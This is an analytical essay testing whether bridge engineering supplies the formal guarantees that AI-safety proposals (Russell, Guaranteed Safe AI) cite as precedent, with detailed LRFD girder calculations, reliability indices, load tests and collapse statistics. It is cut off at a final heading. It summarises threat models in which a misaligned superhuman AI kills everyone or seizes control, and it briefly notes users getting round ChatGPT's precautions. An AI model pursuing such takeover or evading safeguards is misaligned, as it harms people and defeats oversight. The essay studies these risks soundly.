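# Where the assurance behind bridges, aircraft and ciphers comes from

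## The claim that designed systems come with guarantees

People cross bridges, board airliners and send bank details through ciphers without being able to check the work behind any of them. They rely on *assurance*, which is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, together with the evidence that justifies it. Engineers get that evidence by calculating, building things stronger than the calculations require, running tests, studying failures and, in a few places, proving theorems. Such a theorem gives a *formal guarantee*, a statement that holds for every case a mathematical model covers, provided the model's assumptions are true.

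Artificial intelligence has made this mixture of evidence a subject of dispute. The neural networks behind chatbots and driverless cars learn their behaviour from data, and nobody can yet work out everything a trained network will do by inspecting it. Some researchers therefore argue that AI developers should have to meet the standard that older branches of engineering apply before a product reaches the public. Several of them describe that standard as proof, which is a factual claim about how the older branches work.

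### Russell's birds

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the best-known AI textbook, made the comparison through a parable in a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024). In his alternative history, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane loses out to the breeding of larger and larger birds. Once the birds reach a wingspan of 150 or 200 feet, they can carry passengers, and most of the investment goes to them. The breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to approve a bird for passenger service. The FAA refuses because in every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. It tells the breeders they can come back when they can prove the birds safe "with very high probability", but they lobby Congress to scrap the rules instead.

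Russell rejects the complaint that AI companies cannot comply with any rule requiring a confident statement about safety. He says the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements, and that this is their problem. He wants "an upfront proof" from developers, "as we do for medicines, and airplanes, and nuclear power plants". The proof would only have to cover a few "red lines", such as an AI copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. He thinks safety as a whole is too vague to define.

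Russell uses "proof" in more than one sense, and much depends on which he means. Early in the talk he asks for "formal mathematical guarantees" and for systems built so that they would need no testing. The FAA in his parable asks for something weaker, a high probability of few accidents. Medicines, the first item on his list, are approved on the basis of clinical trials rather than mathematical proof. A year earlier, Fortune (2023) reported, he had asked an audience whether they would board a plane that no one had ever tested. His written evidence to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), sets a requirement broad enough to cover all of these: a product must "demonstrably meet specified safety criteria" before sale, and the provider must show that it does.

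He has repeated the demand since, still meaning different things by it. In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt (2026) that AI companies must prove their systems safe and beneficial, and added that "safe" is easy to define for an aircraft (it should not touch the ground unless you want it to) but hard for an AI with countless uses. He said that a letter he and others had written in December 2025 asked for a way of making human-level AI safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. That is a test of opinion, though presumably of informed opinion. The same month he retold the bird story in a question session, which Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises. There he suggested one chance in 100 million per year as a tolerable risk of human extinction. His example of proof before deployment was an endurance test: according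 to the summary, aircraft engines must run for 80,000 hours without failure. That would take nine years on the test stand and is almost certainly wrong as reported, but it shows that the evidence he had in mind was test results. By October 2026, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he was calling perfect alignment between machines and people unattainable.

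Others draw on the same industries but ask for something other than proof. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that AI firms should imitate the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power, as Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* recounts. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his phrase "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

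### Grown and crafted

The best-known wording of the contrast comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who write in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) reports that they compare AI developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour.

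In a designed system such as a thermostat, an engineer can find the line of the program that turns the heating on at 18 degrees, and can work out what will happen at 17 degrees without trying it. A *trained system* has no such line. It begins as billions of numbers, called weights, with random values. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, a computer feeds the network an input, checks the output, and adjusts every weight slightly according to whether that weight made the correct answer more or less probable. After billions of rounds, the outputs are good. Engineers wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights and chose the data, but they did not write the rules that the finished network follows, and they cannot find those rules just by looking at the weights.

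Real products often combine conventional software with trained networks. In AlphaGo, the Go-playing program Russell cites in his Senate evidence, conventional software searches through possible future moves, while trained networks choose which moves to explore and judge the resulting positions. He also recalls that for most of AI's history, researchers designed components and combined them, much as engineers do in aeronautics or nuclear engineering, and could usually predict whether a given change would help.

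In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), specialists in critical computer systems, describe the established approach to assuring flight controls and reactor shutdown systems. It requires above all that engineers understand almost completely how the system works, what could go wrong and what prevents it. They set this out in an assurance case, or *safety case* where the subject is safety, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone is not enough, because the tolerable failure rates are so low that the tests would take impossibly long. Engineers lack the required understanding of trained systems, because training produces behaviour by experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose placing as little trust as possible in the trained part and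 surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers do understand. On their account, engineers have an understanding of designed systems that they lack for trained ones, but that understanding is not a mathematical proof.

### A proposal for guarantees

The most developed attempt to supply the missing guarantees is a position paper by seventeen researchers, Russell among them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, start from a distrust of testing. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, they point out, and users got round its precautions within a day of release. They propose instead to equip an AI system with three things:

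- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

For a driverless car, the world model would describe the car's own parts, other road users, the weather and the shape of the road. The specification would be a ranked list of rules for driving lawfully and avoiding harm. Onboard monitors would check for signs that the model's assumptions no longer held and, if they found any, hand control to a backup.

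Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" broadly. The strongest form is a proof that the system obeys the specification for all inputs, but they also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation and, in harder cases, an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate as computation increases. They grade verifiers from 0, which means no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which means a proof short enough for people to read and check. Only the top three grades count as strong, and the lowest of those requires a known limit on how much of the system's range remains unchecked, but no proof of perfect behaviour.

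They acknowledge that any such result is only as good as the world model, and calculate how uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI stays within the specification for *n* steps of the model. Then the probability that it does so in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9 per cent if the chance of error per step is one in a million, but about 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand, even though the proof is equally valid within the model in both cases.

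Their framework also covers both grown and crafted systems. It does not matter how the AI was made, or whether anyone can interpret it, provided the verifier can approve its outputs. In terms of Russell's parable, the FAA might certify a bird if a trustworthy mechanism checked each of its movements first. As precedents, they cite the certification of aircraft, reactors and medical devices. They also briefly mention bridges, which they say became far safer as theory improved.

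### The argument from no second try

MIRI's researchers expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). A catastrophe of that size would leave nobody to apply the lessons, which is the reason for wanting so much assurance before deployment. No single author states the whole argument in the form below. The first three premises come from Yudkowsky and Soares, and most of the rest come from Russell and the Guaranteed Safe AI group.

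1. Companies may build AI that is far more capable than people, and with present methods its goals are likely to differ from those its makers intended.
2. Such an AI could kill everyone or take control for good, so the first serious failure would also be the last.
3. Tests on weaker AI cannot settle how the stronger AI will behave, because an AI that people can safely test is one that does not yet have this power.
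4. Justified confidence must therefore exist before the first deployment, and trial and error cannot provide it.
5. Other engineering fields have guarantees of the kind AI lacks: their products come with proofs, or something close to proofs, before anyone depends on them. **(This is the premise under test.)**
6. It is reasonable to hold AI developers to the standard that other engineers already meet.

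Conclusion: developers should not deploy such an AI until they can offer a guarantee of that kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves conclude that all work towards superhuman AI should stop, and they have little need for premise 5. According to Kraus, they compare the problem with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security because these fields are difficult: faults in a probe show up after launch, a chain reaction can speed up faster than its operators can respond, and an attacker looks for the one case the defender forgot. Russell also cites reactors, but as a model of proof before use rather than as a warning.

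Kraus doubts the first three premises. Giving an AI the intended goals may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think (premise 1), and an AI with the wrong goals might still fail to overthrow humanity, since intelligence is not the same as power (premise 2). The objection to premise 3 bears most directly on testing. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI which people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, and they compare relying on such tests to trusting a Mars craft based on trials on Earth. Kraus objects that they never explain why the two regimes should be so sharply separated. If capability rises in small steps, engineers might learn a good deal about each generation from the one before.

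The first four premises could all be true even if no engineer had ever guaranteed anything. Premise 5 adds a precedent. It makes the demand on AI companies look ordinary by presenting it as one that aircraft makers already meet. Without it, someone who wants guarantees first would have to defend them as a new standard, based on the stakes alone.

### Kinds of evidence

Checking the premise means asking of each designed thing what its users' confidence rests on. Six kinds of evidence come up again and again.

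- A *proof* derives a statement about every case in a model from stated assumptions. Someone who proves that a sorting program always returns its list in order has dealt with lists that nobody will ever type in.
- A *calculation from a model* predicts a particular quantity. An engineer puts the length, shape and stiffness of a shelf into an equation and finds how far it will sag under forty books.
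- A *margin* is capacity beyond the expected need. If the heaviest load a hook will meet is one tonne and its designer makes it to withstand five, it has a *safety factor* of five.
- A *test* subjects the thing, or a specimen of it, to known conditions. A manufacturer fills a tank with water at twice its working pressure and looks for leaks.
- A *service record* is the accumulated history of use, failures included, of a system or its close relatives. A hospital trusts a pump because thousands like it have run for ten years and the few breakdowns had causes that the maker has since removed.
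- A *failed attack* is an attempt by a capable opponent to defeat the thing that comes to nothing. Locksmiths spend years trying to pick a new lock and give up; the equivalent for ciphers, the attempt to break one without its key, is *cryptanalysis*.

These forms of assurance become available at different times, which matters a great deal if there is no second try. An engineer can have a proof, a calculation and a margin before the system exists. Tests and attacks need at least a specimen, and a service record needs people to have already depended on the system or something very like it.

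### Proofs and the physical world

In 2024, Andrew Dickson raised a general objection to guarantees for AI, arguing that proofs hold for systems of symbols, while the dangers lie in the physical world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer running the software. Mars missions had failed about half the time, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounted for roughly a fifth of the risk.

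Dickson adds several practical difficulties. For many of the threats that worry people most, such as a harmful new virus, nobody has a model good enough to prove things about, and nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail to use one. Even a perfect proof about a DNA-making machine would leave its buyer wondering whether the machine on the bench was the one in the proof. (How well software engineers can prove that a program follows its own specification is a further dispute.)

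Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They write that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also suggest that an AI could reliably carry out elaborate dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to model. This last reply looks weaker than the others, because an AI might predict well enough to do harm in one way, while its overseers have to rule out every way it could do harm. A better answer to Dickson may be that some of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples are modest. Proving that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body, though someone still has to draw up the right list.

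Dickson's objection applies well beyond AI, however. Dickson argues that structural engineers' models of bridges and buildings give only estimates of how likely a structure is to fail, and maintains that no engineered system today comes with the kind of formal guarantee about its physical behaviour that the AI proposals envisage. If that is right, the makers of metal aeroplanes have never given the FAA such a proof either, and it matters what they gave it instead.

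## A highway bridge: calculation, safety margin and load test

Many short highway bridges in the United States are a row of parallel steel girders with a road on top. The American Institute of Steel Construction's *Navigating Routine Steel Bridge Design* (2025) calls this type a "workhorse" and explains how engineers can streamline its design. Such a bridge should come with something close to a proof, if any large physical structure does.

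### One girder

Barker (2025) gives the figures for one such girder in a design example for the American Iron and Steel Institute. The bridge is 50 feet long, and eleven girders, five feet apart, carry its four lanes. Each girder is a standard I-shaped beam about 30 inches deep, weighing 108 pounds per foot. Its steel begins to stretch permanently at a stress of 50,000 pounds per square inch, called its yield strength.

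The designer first calculates how strongly each load bends the girder. This *bending moment* is a force multiplied by a distance, and American engineers usually express it in foot-kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds). When an even weight of *w* per foot rests on a beam of length *L* supported at each end, the moment in the middle is *wL*²/8. The roadside barriers put 25 pounds on every foot of Barker's 50-foot girder, so their moment is 25 × 50² ÷ 8, or about 7,800 foot-pounds (7.8 foot-kips).

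That formula is a theorem. It follows from the fact that the forces on a stationary beam must balance, and it holds whatever the beam is made of. But it assumes an idealised beam that turns freely on its supports and carries exactly the stated weight. On a real bridge, the supports may rust and grip the girder, and the deck may be thicker, and so heavier, than the drawings show.

Designers cannot know or prove which trucks will cross the bridge over the coming decades, so they use an imaginary load from the design code of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO). It consists of a standard truck, or a pair of heavy axles, together with an even load along the lane. Designers add a third to the effect of the truck or axles to allow for bouncing, then use approximate formulas to estimate how much of the total reaches one girder. In Barker's example, the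 girder's share is 574.1 foot-kips, nearly three-quarters of everything it has to carry.

### From one safety factor to several

For much of the twentieth century, American designers allowed for uncertainty with a single safety factor. The rule was *R* ≥ *FS* × *Q*, where *R* is the strength of the part, *FS* the safety factor and *Q* the effect of the load. Dennis Mertz, a bridge engineer at the University of Delaware, explains in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008) that code writers chose the factors subjectively, with different values for different loads and materials. The resulting bridges proved safe over time, but nobody could say how safe they were.

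Safety factors were already in use in 1887, when the American engineer George Vose reported in *Bridge Disasters in America* that contracts commonly set a factor of four, five or six, measured against the load that would break the bridge. He thought the term misleading. Iron is useless once it has stretched too far to spring back, and even good iron reaches this *elastic limit* at about half its breaking load, so a nominal factor of six is really a factor of three. With poor iron, the margin is even smaller. The rods in a bridge that collapsed at Tariffville, Connecticut, broke at 47,560 pounds per square inch when engineers tested them afterwards. Traffic could put 22,000 on them, which was less than half their breaking load but more than their elastic limit of 19,000.

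A single factor has another weakness, which Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024) points out: it takes no account of the fact that some loads vary more than others. A designer can calculate the weight of a steel girder quite closely, but can only estimate the heaviest group of trucks that will ever cross it. In the 1960s code writers began to set separate factors for different loads, and in 1994 AASHTO published a code based on *load and resistance factor design* (LRFD). Its basic rule is

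Σ γᵢQᵢ ≤ φRₙ

Each load effect *Q* has its own multiplier γ, usually greater than one. The calculated strength *Rₙ* has a multiplier φ of one or less. The designer adds up the enlarged load effects and checks that the reduced strength at least equals their total.

*AASHTO LRFD Highway Bridge Design Philosophy* (Ajeel and Hassan, 2023) lists the load factors for the basic combination of structure and ordinary traffic as 1.25 for the weight of the structure, 1.50 for the road surfacing and 1.75 for traffic. It gives a strength factor of 0.90 for concrete beams whose reinforcement would stretch well before the beam failed. For steel girders in bending, the AASHTO code uses 1.00, so designers count the full calculated strength. The current tenth edition of the code was published in 2024. In *Approval of the Use of Structural Design Standards*, Burrows (2026) approved it on behalf of the Federal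 Highway Administration without making it compulsory.

With these load factors, Barker's figures give the following result.

| Load on the girder | Moment (foot-kips) | Load factor | Factored moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girder and deck | 168.4 | 1.25 | 210.5 |
| Barriers | 7.8 | 1.25 | 9.8 |
| Surfacing | 35.5 | 1.50 | 53.3 |
| Traffic, with bounce | 574.1 | 1.75 | 1,004.7 |
| Total | 785.8 | | 1,278.2 |

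The factored total is 1.63 times the plain total and takes up 98.2 per cent of the strength the code allows, so the girder passes with almost nothing to spare beyond the required margin. Designers also check that an occasional overload will not leave the girder permanently bent. They enlarge the traffic load by a smaller amount and calculate the stress in the steel, which here is 38,500 pounds per square inch, well below the yield strength of 50,000.

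### The reliability index

LRFD also gave code writers a way to choose the factors by treating both strength and load as uncertain. Girders made to the same drawing differ slightly in strength, and the heaviest load in a bridge's life varies from bridge to bridge. A girder fails if the load on it exceeds its strength.

The usual measure of how unlikely that is, the *reliability index* β, is the gap between average strength and average load effect, measured in standard deviations of their difference. The Transportation Research Board's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (2019) gives the simplest version:

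β = (m_R − m_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

Here m_R and σ_R are the average and standard deviation of the strength, and m_S and σ_S are those of the load effect. A standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their average.

Suppose an invented girder has an average strength of 4,000 foot-kips, with a standard deviation of 400, and the heaviest loading in its life produces an average moment of 2,200 foot-kips, with a standard deviation of 320. The index is the difference between the averages divided by the combined standard deviation, or 1,800 ÷ √(400² + 320²), which is about 3.5. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the load exceeds the strength is about 2 in 10,000.

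Now suppose the girders come from a less consistent supplier, so the standard deviation of strength rises to 500 while the average stays at 4,000. The index falls to 1,800 ÷ 594, or about 3.0, and the probability of failure rises to about 12 in 10,000, between five and six times what it was. A designer who compared only average strength with average load would miss this increase, because the ratio is about 1.8 in both cases.

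### Where the target of 3.5 came from

To turn the index into load factors, code writers needed a target and data on strengths and loads. Andrzej Nowak, a structural engineer then at the University of Michigan, did this work, known as *calibration*, and described it in Report 368 of the National Cooperative Highway Research Program. He wrote the report in 1991, before AASHTO settled the final factors. *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, 2007), which Nowak co-wrote, reviewed his and the code writers' work.

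The calibration relied on a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario because no reliable American data on truck weights existed in the 1980s. Because the surveyors had tried to pick out heavy trucks, the calibrators treated the sample as two weeks of traffic on a road with 1,000 trucks a day. They calculated the moment each truck would cause on spans of 10 to 200 feet, plotted the results, and extended the curves from two weeks to 75 years, a period nearly 2,000 times as long. They left two extremely heavy trucks out of the projection as outliers.

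Elsewhere the calibrators had to rely on judgement. They assumed that one truck in fifteen crosses with another beside it, and that in one in thirty of those cases the two trucks have the same weight and layout. Kulicki and colleagues acknowledge that there were almost no data on how closely the weights of neighbouring trucks are correlated. The allowance for errors in the strength formulas rested "solely" on engineering judgement. Under the terms of the project, the calibrators also had to assume that maintenance would preserve each bridge's original strength and that trucks would not get heavier.

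This work produced a traffic factor of 1.7, which rose to 1.75 when the code writers decided to plan for 5,000 trucks a day. Part of that factor covers loads that designers should expect. According to Kulicki and colleagues, the heaviest loading in 75 years on a bridge with two loaded lanes averages 10 to 20 per cent more than the code's imaginary load, before any allowance for bouncing. However, steel girders are on average about 12 per cent stronger than calculated.

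These data could not determine how safe a bridge should be, so the calibrators calculated the reliability of a sample of existing bridges designed under the previous code. The average index was about 3.5, and they made that the target for the new code. Nowak and Szerszen, in *Structural reliability as applied to highway bridges*, describe the choice of target as an important step, from which the load and strength factors then follow.

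The index varied widely across the sample. Some short bridges had an index of only 1.5, which corresponds to a 6 or 7 per cent chance that a girder will fail, yet Mertz notes in ASPIRE that engineers did not consider them unsafe. The new factors brought different kinds of bridge closer to the same level, but that level came from earlier designers' subjective safety factors and the fact that their bridges had stood up. Mertz, who also worked on the 2007 review, calls it "still relatively subjective".

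Nebraska followed the same reasoning when it adopted LRFD, according to its Department of Transportation's *Bridge Design Manual* (2025). The state had been designing its bridges for a heavier truck than the old national code required. Its engineers raised the traffic factor for main girders on state bridges from 1.75 to 2.0, partly to keep new girders about as large as the old ones. With that factor, the load on Barker's girder would rise by 11 per cent and the design would fail. *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* proposes lower factors instead. It repeated the calculation for the same types of girder and found that the best values were about 10 per cent lower than those in the code.

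So engineers still relied on the service record of older bridges, and they used the mathematics of reliability to apply that record to new designs and make their safety margins more uniform.

### Why engineers call the probabilities notional

If 6 or 7 per cent of the girders in certain short bridges really failed, people would have noticed the failures. Structural engineers therefore call such probabilities *notional*, meaning that they come from agreed rules and are useful for comparing designs, but do not predict how many bridges will fall down.

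One reason is that the answer depends on the far ends of the curves, where there are hardly any data. In the first example above, both strength and load followed the normal curve, and the probability of failure was about 2.2 in 10,000. The calibrators assumed that strength follows a lopsided curve called the lognormal, which has fewer very low values. With that curve and the same averages and standard deviations, the probability drops to about 0.8 in 10,000. If the load is lognormal too, the probability rises to about 3 in 10,000. No test on a few dozen girders could show which curve is right so far from the average, so engineers agree on the curves in advance. JCSS's *Reliability*, a chapter of a model code by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, tells them to use standardised distributions except in special situations.

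Another reason is that the index describes only one girder. When a steel girder in a row of eleven begins to fail, it usually bends a long way before it breaks, and the deck transfers some of the girder's load to the neighbouring girders. Mertz therefore thinks the probability of the whole bridge failing is much lower than 2 in 10,000.

The figure is too low in other respects. It leaves out gross errors, such as an engineer misplacing a decimal point, a fabricator using the wrong grade of steel or a contractor leaving out bolts. The calibrators allowed for some human error when they widened the scatter in the weight of the structure, but that covers only small errors, such as a slab poured slightly too thick. *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety*, a 1983 paper, argues that engineers should describe safety with two separate numbers, one for the calculated probability and the other for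 how prone a project is to gross error. There is no agreed formula for the second. The figure also omits corrosion, because of the assumption about maintenance. The calculation behind the 3.5 considers only traffic and the bridge's own weight, so ship collisions, floods and earthquakes need separate checks.

Some of these errors and omissions make bridges look safer than they are and others make them look less safe, and nobody can tell from the index alone which effect is larger. One has to count collapses to find out how often bridges actually fall.

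### What a load test shows

Engineers have long tested bridges by parking heavy trucks on them, sometimes as part of the opening ceremony, and bridges in Serbia, Switzerland and France have collapsed during the test. According to the Transportation Research Board, load tests became less important in the twentieth century as calculation improved. France, Italy and Switzerland still require one before a new bridge opens. Other countries reserve them for very long or unusual bridges, so an ordinary American girder like Barker's would probably go into service without one.

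Vose dismissed these tests. He wrote that holding up a heavy load shows only that a bridge "did not break down at that time", and that every defective bridge that ever fell had passed exactly the same test. In one of his cases, the makers of a cheap highway bridge put 58,000 pounds on a 122-foot span. This was less than a quarter of the load they had promised it would carry safely, but the bridge held and the county commissioners were satisfied. The same company had built an almost identical bridge elsewhere and tested it with almost the same load. Within ten years that bridge collapsed under a single team of horses and a little snow, which together weighed no more than half the test load.

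Surviving such a test does provide some evidence, so Vose goes too far when he says that it "means absolutely nothing". The reliability calculation shows how much. The second invented girder has an average strength of 4,000, a standard deviation of 500 and a failure probability of about 12 in 10,000. If engineers load it until the total moment reaches 3,000 and it survives without damage, its strength must be at least 3,000. When they cut off the part of the curve below that value, scale up the rest and recalculate, the probability of failure falls to about 1 in 10,000.

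A gentler test is much less informative. Surviving a moment of 2,200, the average for the heaviest loading the girder will ever meet, would lower the probability of failure only from 12 to 11 in 10,000. The commissioners' test was similarly gentle. A severe test tells us more but is also more dangerous, because the girder had about one chance in 44 of breaking during the test at 3,000. An aircraft manufacturer can load a specimen wing until it snaps, but a bridge owner usually has only one bridge and wants to keep using it.

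The calculation also assumes that the test leaves the girder as strong as it was before, and Vose's objection is strongest against this assumption. He describes how a heavy train can cross a weak bridge in apparent safety but cripple it, so that a much lighter train later falls through. An onlooker who sees the bridge still standing cannot tell whether the load has overstrained it.

### Measuring strain

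Engineers now answer Vose by attaching gauges to the girders to measure *strain*, the amount by which a material stretches or shortens under load, as a fraction of its length. Steel with a yield strength of 50,000 pounds per square inch yields at a strain of about 0.17 per cent. If the strain rises in proportion to the load and returns to zero when the trucks leave, the steel has stayed within its elastic limit.

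The Transportation Research Board distinguishes two types of test. In a *diagnostic* test, engineers apply a small fraction of the design load and compare the measured strains with the calculated ones. They can see how the girders share the load and correct their model if it is wrong. The test does not measure the bridge's strength, and its results can make the bridge seem stronger than it is. A rusted support may hold the end of a girder so firmly that the girder bends less than it should, but this effect disappears once the support is repaired. The deck may help the girders under ordinary traffic and then slip under a heavy load. Engineers have to identify such effects and remove them from the model before using the model to judge what the bridge can carry.

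A *proof* test uses loads at least as large as those in the design rules. AASHTO's manual for existing bridges starts with a target of 1.4 times the traffic load in question, including the allowance for bouncing. Engineers raise this by 10 per cent if the bridge has no spare load path, and by another 10 per cent if it is in poor condition, but they may take off 5 per cent after a thorough inspection. They calculate beforehand the load the bridge should withstand and the point at which they will stop. Then they add the load in steps, removing it after each one and watching the gauges throughout. On a steel bridge, they may decide to stop when the total strain, including the strain from the bridge's own weight, reaches 90 per cent of the yield strain. If the bridge shows distress before they reach the target, they base its rating on the load it carried, reduced by 12 per cent.

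This procedure addresses most of Vose's complaints. The calculation comes first, the load is big enough to be informative, and the engineers find out whether they have damaged the bridge. It works less well for some concrete bridges, which can fail suddenly with little warning from the gauges. No test can show what ten more winters of road salt will do, so the owner also needs inspectors and perhaps another test later.

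### Arithmetic, iron and inspectors

Vose wanted an end to buying bridges on trust more than he wanted better load tests. His near-copy that fell under a team and some snow was probably a span of the bridge at Groveland, Massachusetts. He describes that bridge separately, and it collapsed in the same way in January 1881. The company had guaranteed a load that would put 50,000 pounds on each square inch of iron, though the iron could safely bear at most 15,000. He says "five minutes of honest arithmetic" would have condemned the bridge on the day it was finished.

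Calculating the forces is the most rigorous part of bridge engineering. In a simple bridge, they follow from the loads and dimensions by mechanics, and two competent engineers working separately should get the same answer. After a bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, fell under a passenger train and killed more than eighty people, a committee of the state legislature found safety factors as low as 1.6 and 1.2 in some parts, even without allowing for the jolting of the train. The committee concluded that a careful examination could have exposed the faults at any time after the bridge was built.

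Calculating a bridge's strength requires accurate figures for its material, and here too Vose cited good practice. The Cincinnati Southern Railway required its iron to withstand 25,000 pounds per square inch without stretching permanently, and to bend sharply when cold without cracking. He believed that a specification like this, "properly carried out", would have kept the Tariffville rods out of any bridge. No inspection found the weakness in those rods, which an ordinary inspection would not have revealed.

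His other requirement was that the buyer employ its own engineer to check the builder's plans and calculations and send inspectors to look at the materials and the work. Modern guidance still includes such checks, which now extend to software. The American Institute of Steel Construction advises designers to verify that a program calculates correctly before they first rely on it, and says that its own guidance does not replace examination by a licensed engineer. Independent checking is also the main defence against the gross errors that the reliability index excludes.

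Vose wrote that any bridge failing these checks is bad, but one that passes may still fall under its first train, because the calculation assumes that the parts act together as the designer intended, which depends on how well they are joined.

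## American bridge collapses since the 1870s

If theory makes bridges safe, collapses should have become rarer as the theory improved. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that "a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering" then brought failures below 0.4 per cent per decade. An improvement of that size, more than sixtyfold, would be a strong precedent for requiring AI developers to have a theory before they deploy anything.

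### One in four

David McCullough writes in a footnote to *The Great Bridge*, his history of the Brooklyn Bridge, that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built". The blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870's* (2020) reproduces the footnote, which gives no source for either number.

The figure of forty a year matches Vose, who wrote in 1887 that at least forty bridges fell in the United States every year. He seems to have combined two totals for the past ten years. More than 200 railroad bridges had broken down, and bridge-builders estimated that at least 200 highway bridges had too. Vose thought the highway estimate was far too low. I can't easily tell which ten years he meant, because he had published most of the text earlier in a railway journal. Still, he was an engineer writing at the time, and forty a year is a reasonable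 minimum.

The "one in four" figure is much weaker. Vose does not say how many bridges Americans were building, and forty would be a quarter of the total only if the country built about 160 a year. Cain's *Road mileage operated by railroads* shows that the companies that reported their earnings ran 44,614 miles of railroad in 1871 and 82,146 in 1880. That is an increase of about 4,200 miles a year, though part of it may only be better reporting. At that rate, 160 bridges a year would mean one for every 26 miles of new track and none for roads. Yet Vose describes large firms that measured their completed bridges in miles.

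A better guide to the total is an 1888 estimate of 208,749 bridges on some 150,000 miles of railway, or about 1.4 per mile. At that density the new lines of the 1870s would have needed roughly 50,000 bridges, and 200 collapses would be 0.4 per cent of them. This happens to equal the modern figure, but bridges were not necessarily as safe then as now, because many of the 208,749 were small wooden trestles and Vose's count must have missed some collapses. Even so, 25 per cent cannot be right for bridges in general. McCullough's ratio may originally have described a narrower class, such as large iron bridges.

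Dalrymple and colleagues also slightly changed the meaning of McCullough's claim. McCullough compares the number of bridges that fell with the number built, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues say that a quarter of the bridges built that decade fell before it ended. Some of the bridges that fell must have been older. Vose complains of wooden ones that had been rotting for 25 years.

Vose blamed dishonest builders, ignorant buyers and useless inspectors, not a lack of theory. The American engineer Squire Whipple had already published a method for calculating the forces in a truss (a frame of straight bars joined in triangles) in 1847. In one state, the railroad commissioners knew that a certain bridge was rotten and reported every year from 1874 to 1877 that it had to be removed or rebuilt. After a public protest in 1878, they ran an engine over it and pronounced it "safe for the present".

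### One in 4,700

Dalrymple and colleagues cite 2014 work by Wesley Cook, a civil engineer, for the modern figure. In a related 2015 paper, Cook and two co-authors analysed 25 years of records from one state transportation department. They found that an average of one bridge in 4,700 failed each year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from one in 6,900 to one in 2,700. Over a decade that is 0.21 per cent, or 0.37 per cent at the highest rate in the interval, which may be where "less than 0.4 per cent" comes from. The rates in six other states fell within the same interval. Cook and his co-authors estimated 128 failures a year nationwide.

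Other researchers have found far fewer. In *A Study of U.S. Bridge Failures (1980-2012)*, Lee, Mohan and colleagues (2013) collected 1,062 American cases from a 33-year period, or about 32 a year. Missing data probably explains much of the difference. No federal agency keeps a national list, so researchers depend on one that New York State began after the Schoharie Creek bridge collapsed in 1987. Other states contribute voluntarily. In *Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data*, Wirkijowski and Moon (2020) point out that some states have reported no new failures in periods when other publications documented collapses on their roads.

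Cook found no period of construction whose bridges were clearly more likely to fail than those from any other. Changes in design specifications and maintenance rules also did not appear to have reduced the failure rate significantly. These findings are awkward for the argument of Dalrymple and colleagues, who cite Cook on the benefits of theory.

He could easily have missed a moderate improvement, though, because one state loses few bridges in 25 years. The old bridges in his data are also survivors, since the worst of their generation had already collapsed or been replaced. And data from recent decades cannot show what happened between the 1870s and the first modern codes, when the largest gains probably came.

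A later analysis by Montalvo and Cook, *Validating Common Collapse Conjectures in U.S. Bridges*, suggests the opposite. They compared 428 bridges that collapsed between 1992 and 2014 with about 610,000 in service, and concluded that better specifications were making bridges last longer, through higher design loads and more clearance for traffic underneath. The evidence on clearance is slight, because the median was 4.9 metres for bridges that collapsed after a collision and 5.1 metres for bridges in service. Bridges that inspectors had classed as structurally deficient made up 46 per cent of the collapses but only 9 per cent of the bridges in service, so condition seems to matter a great deal.

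### Seventy times the design figure

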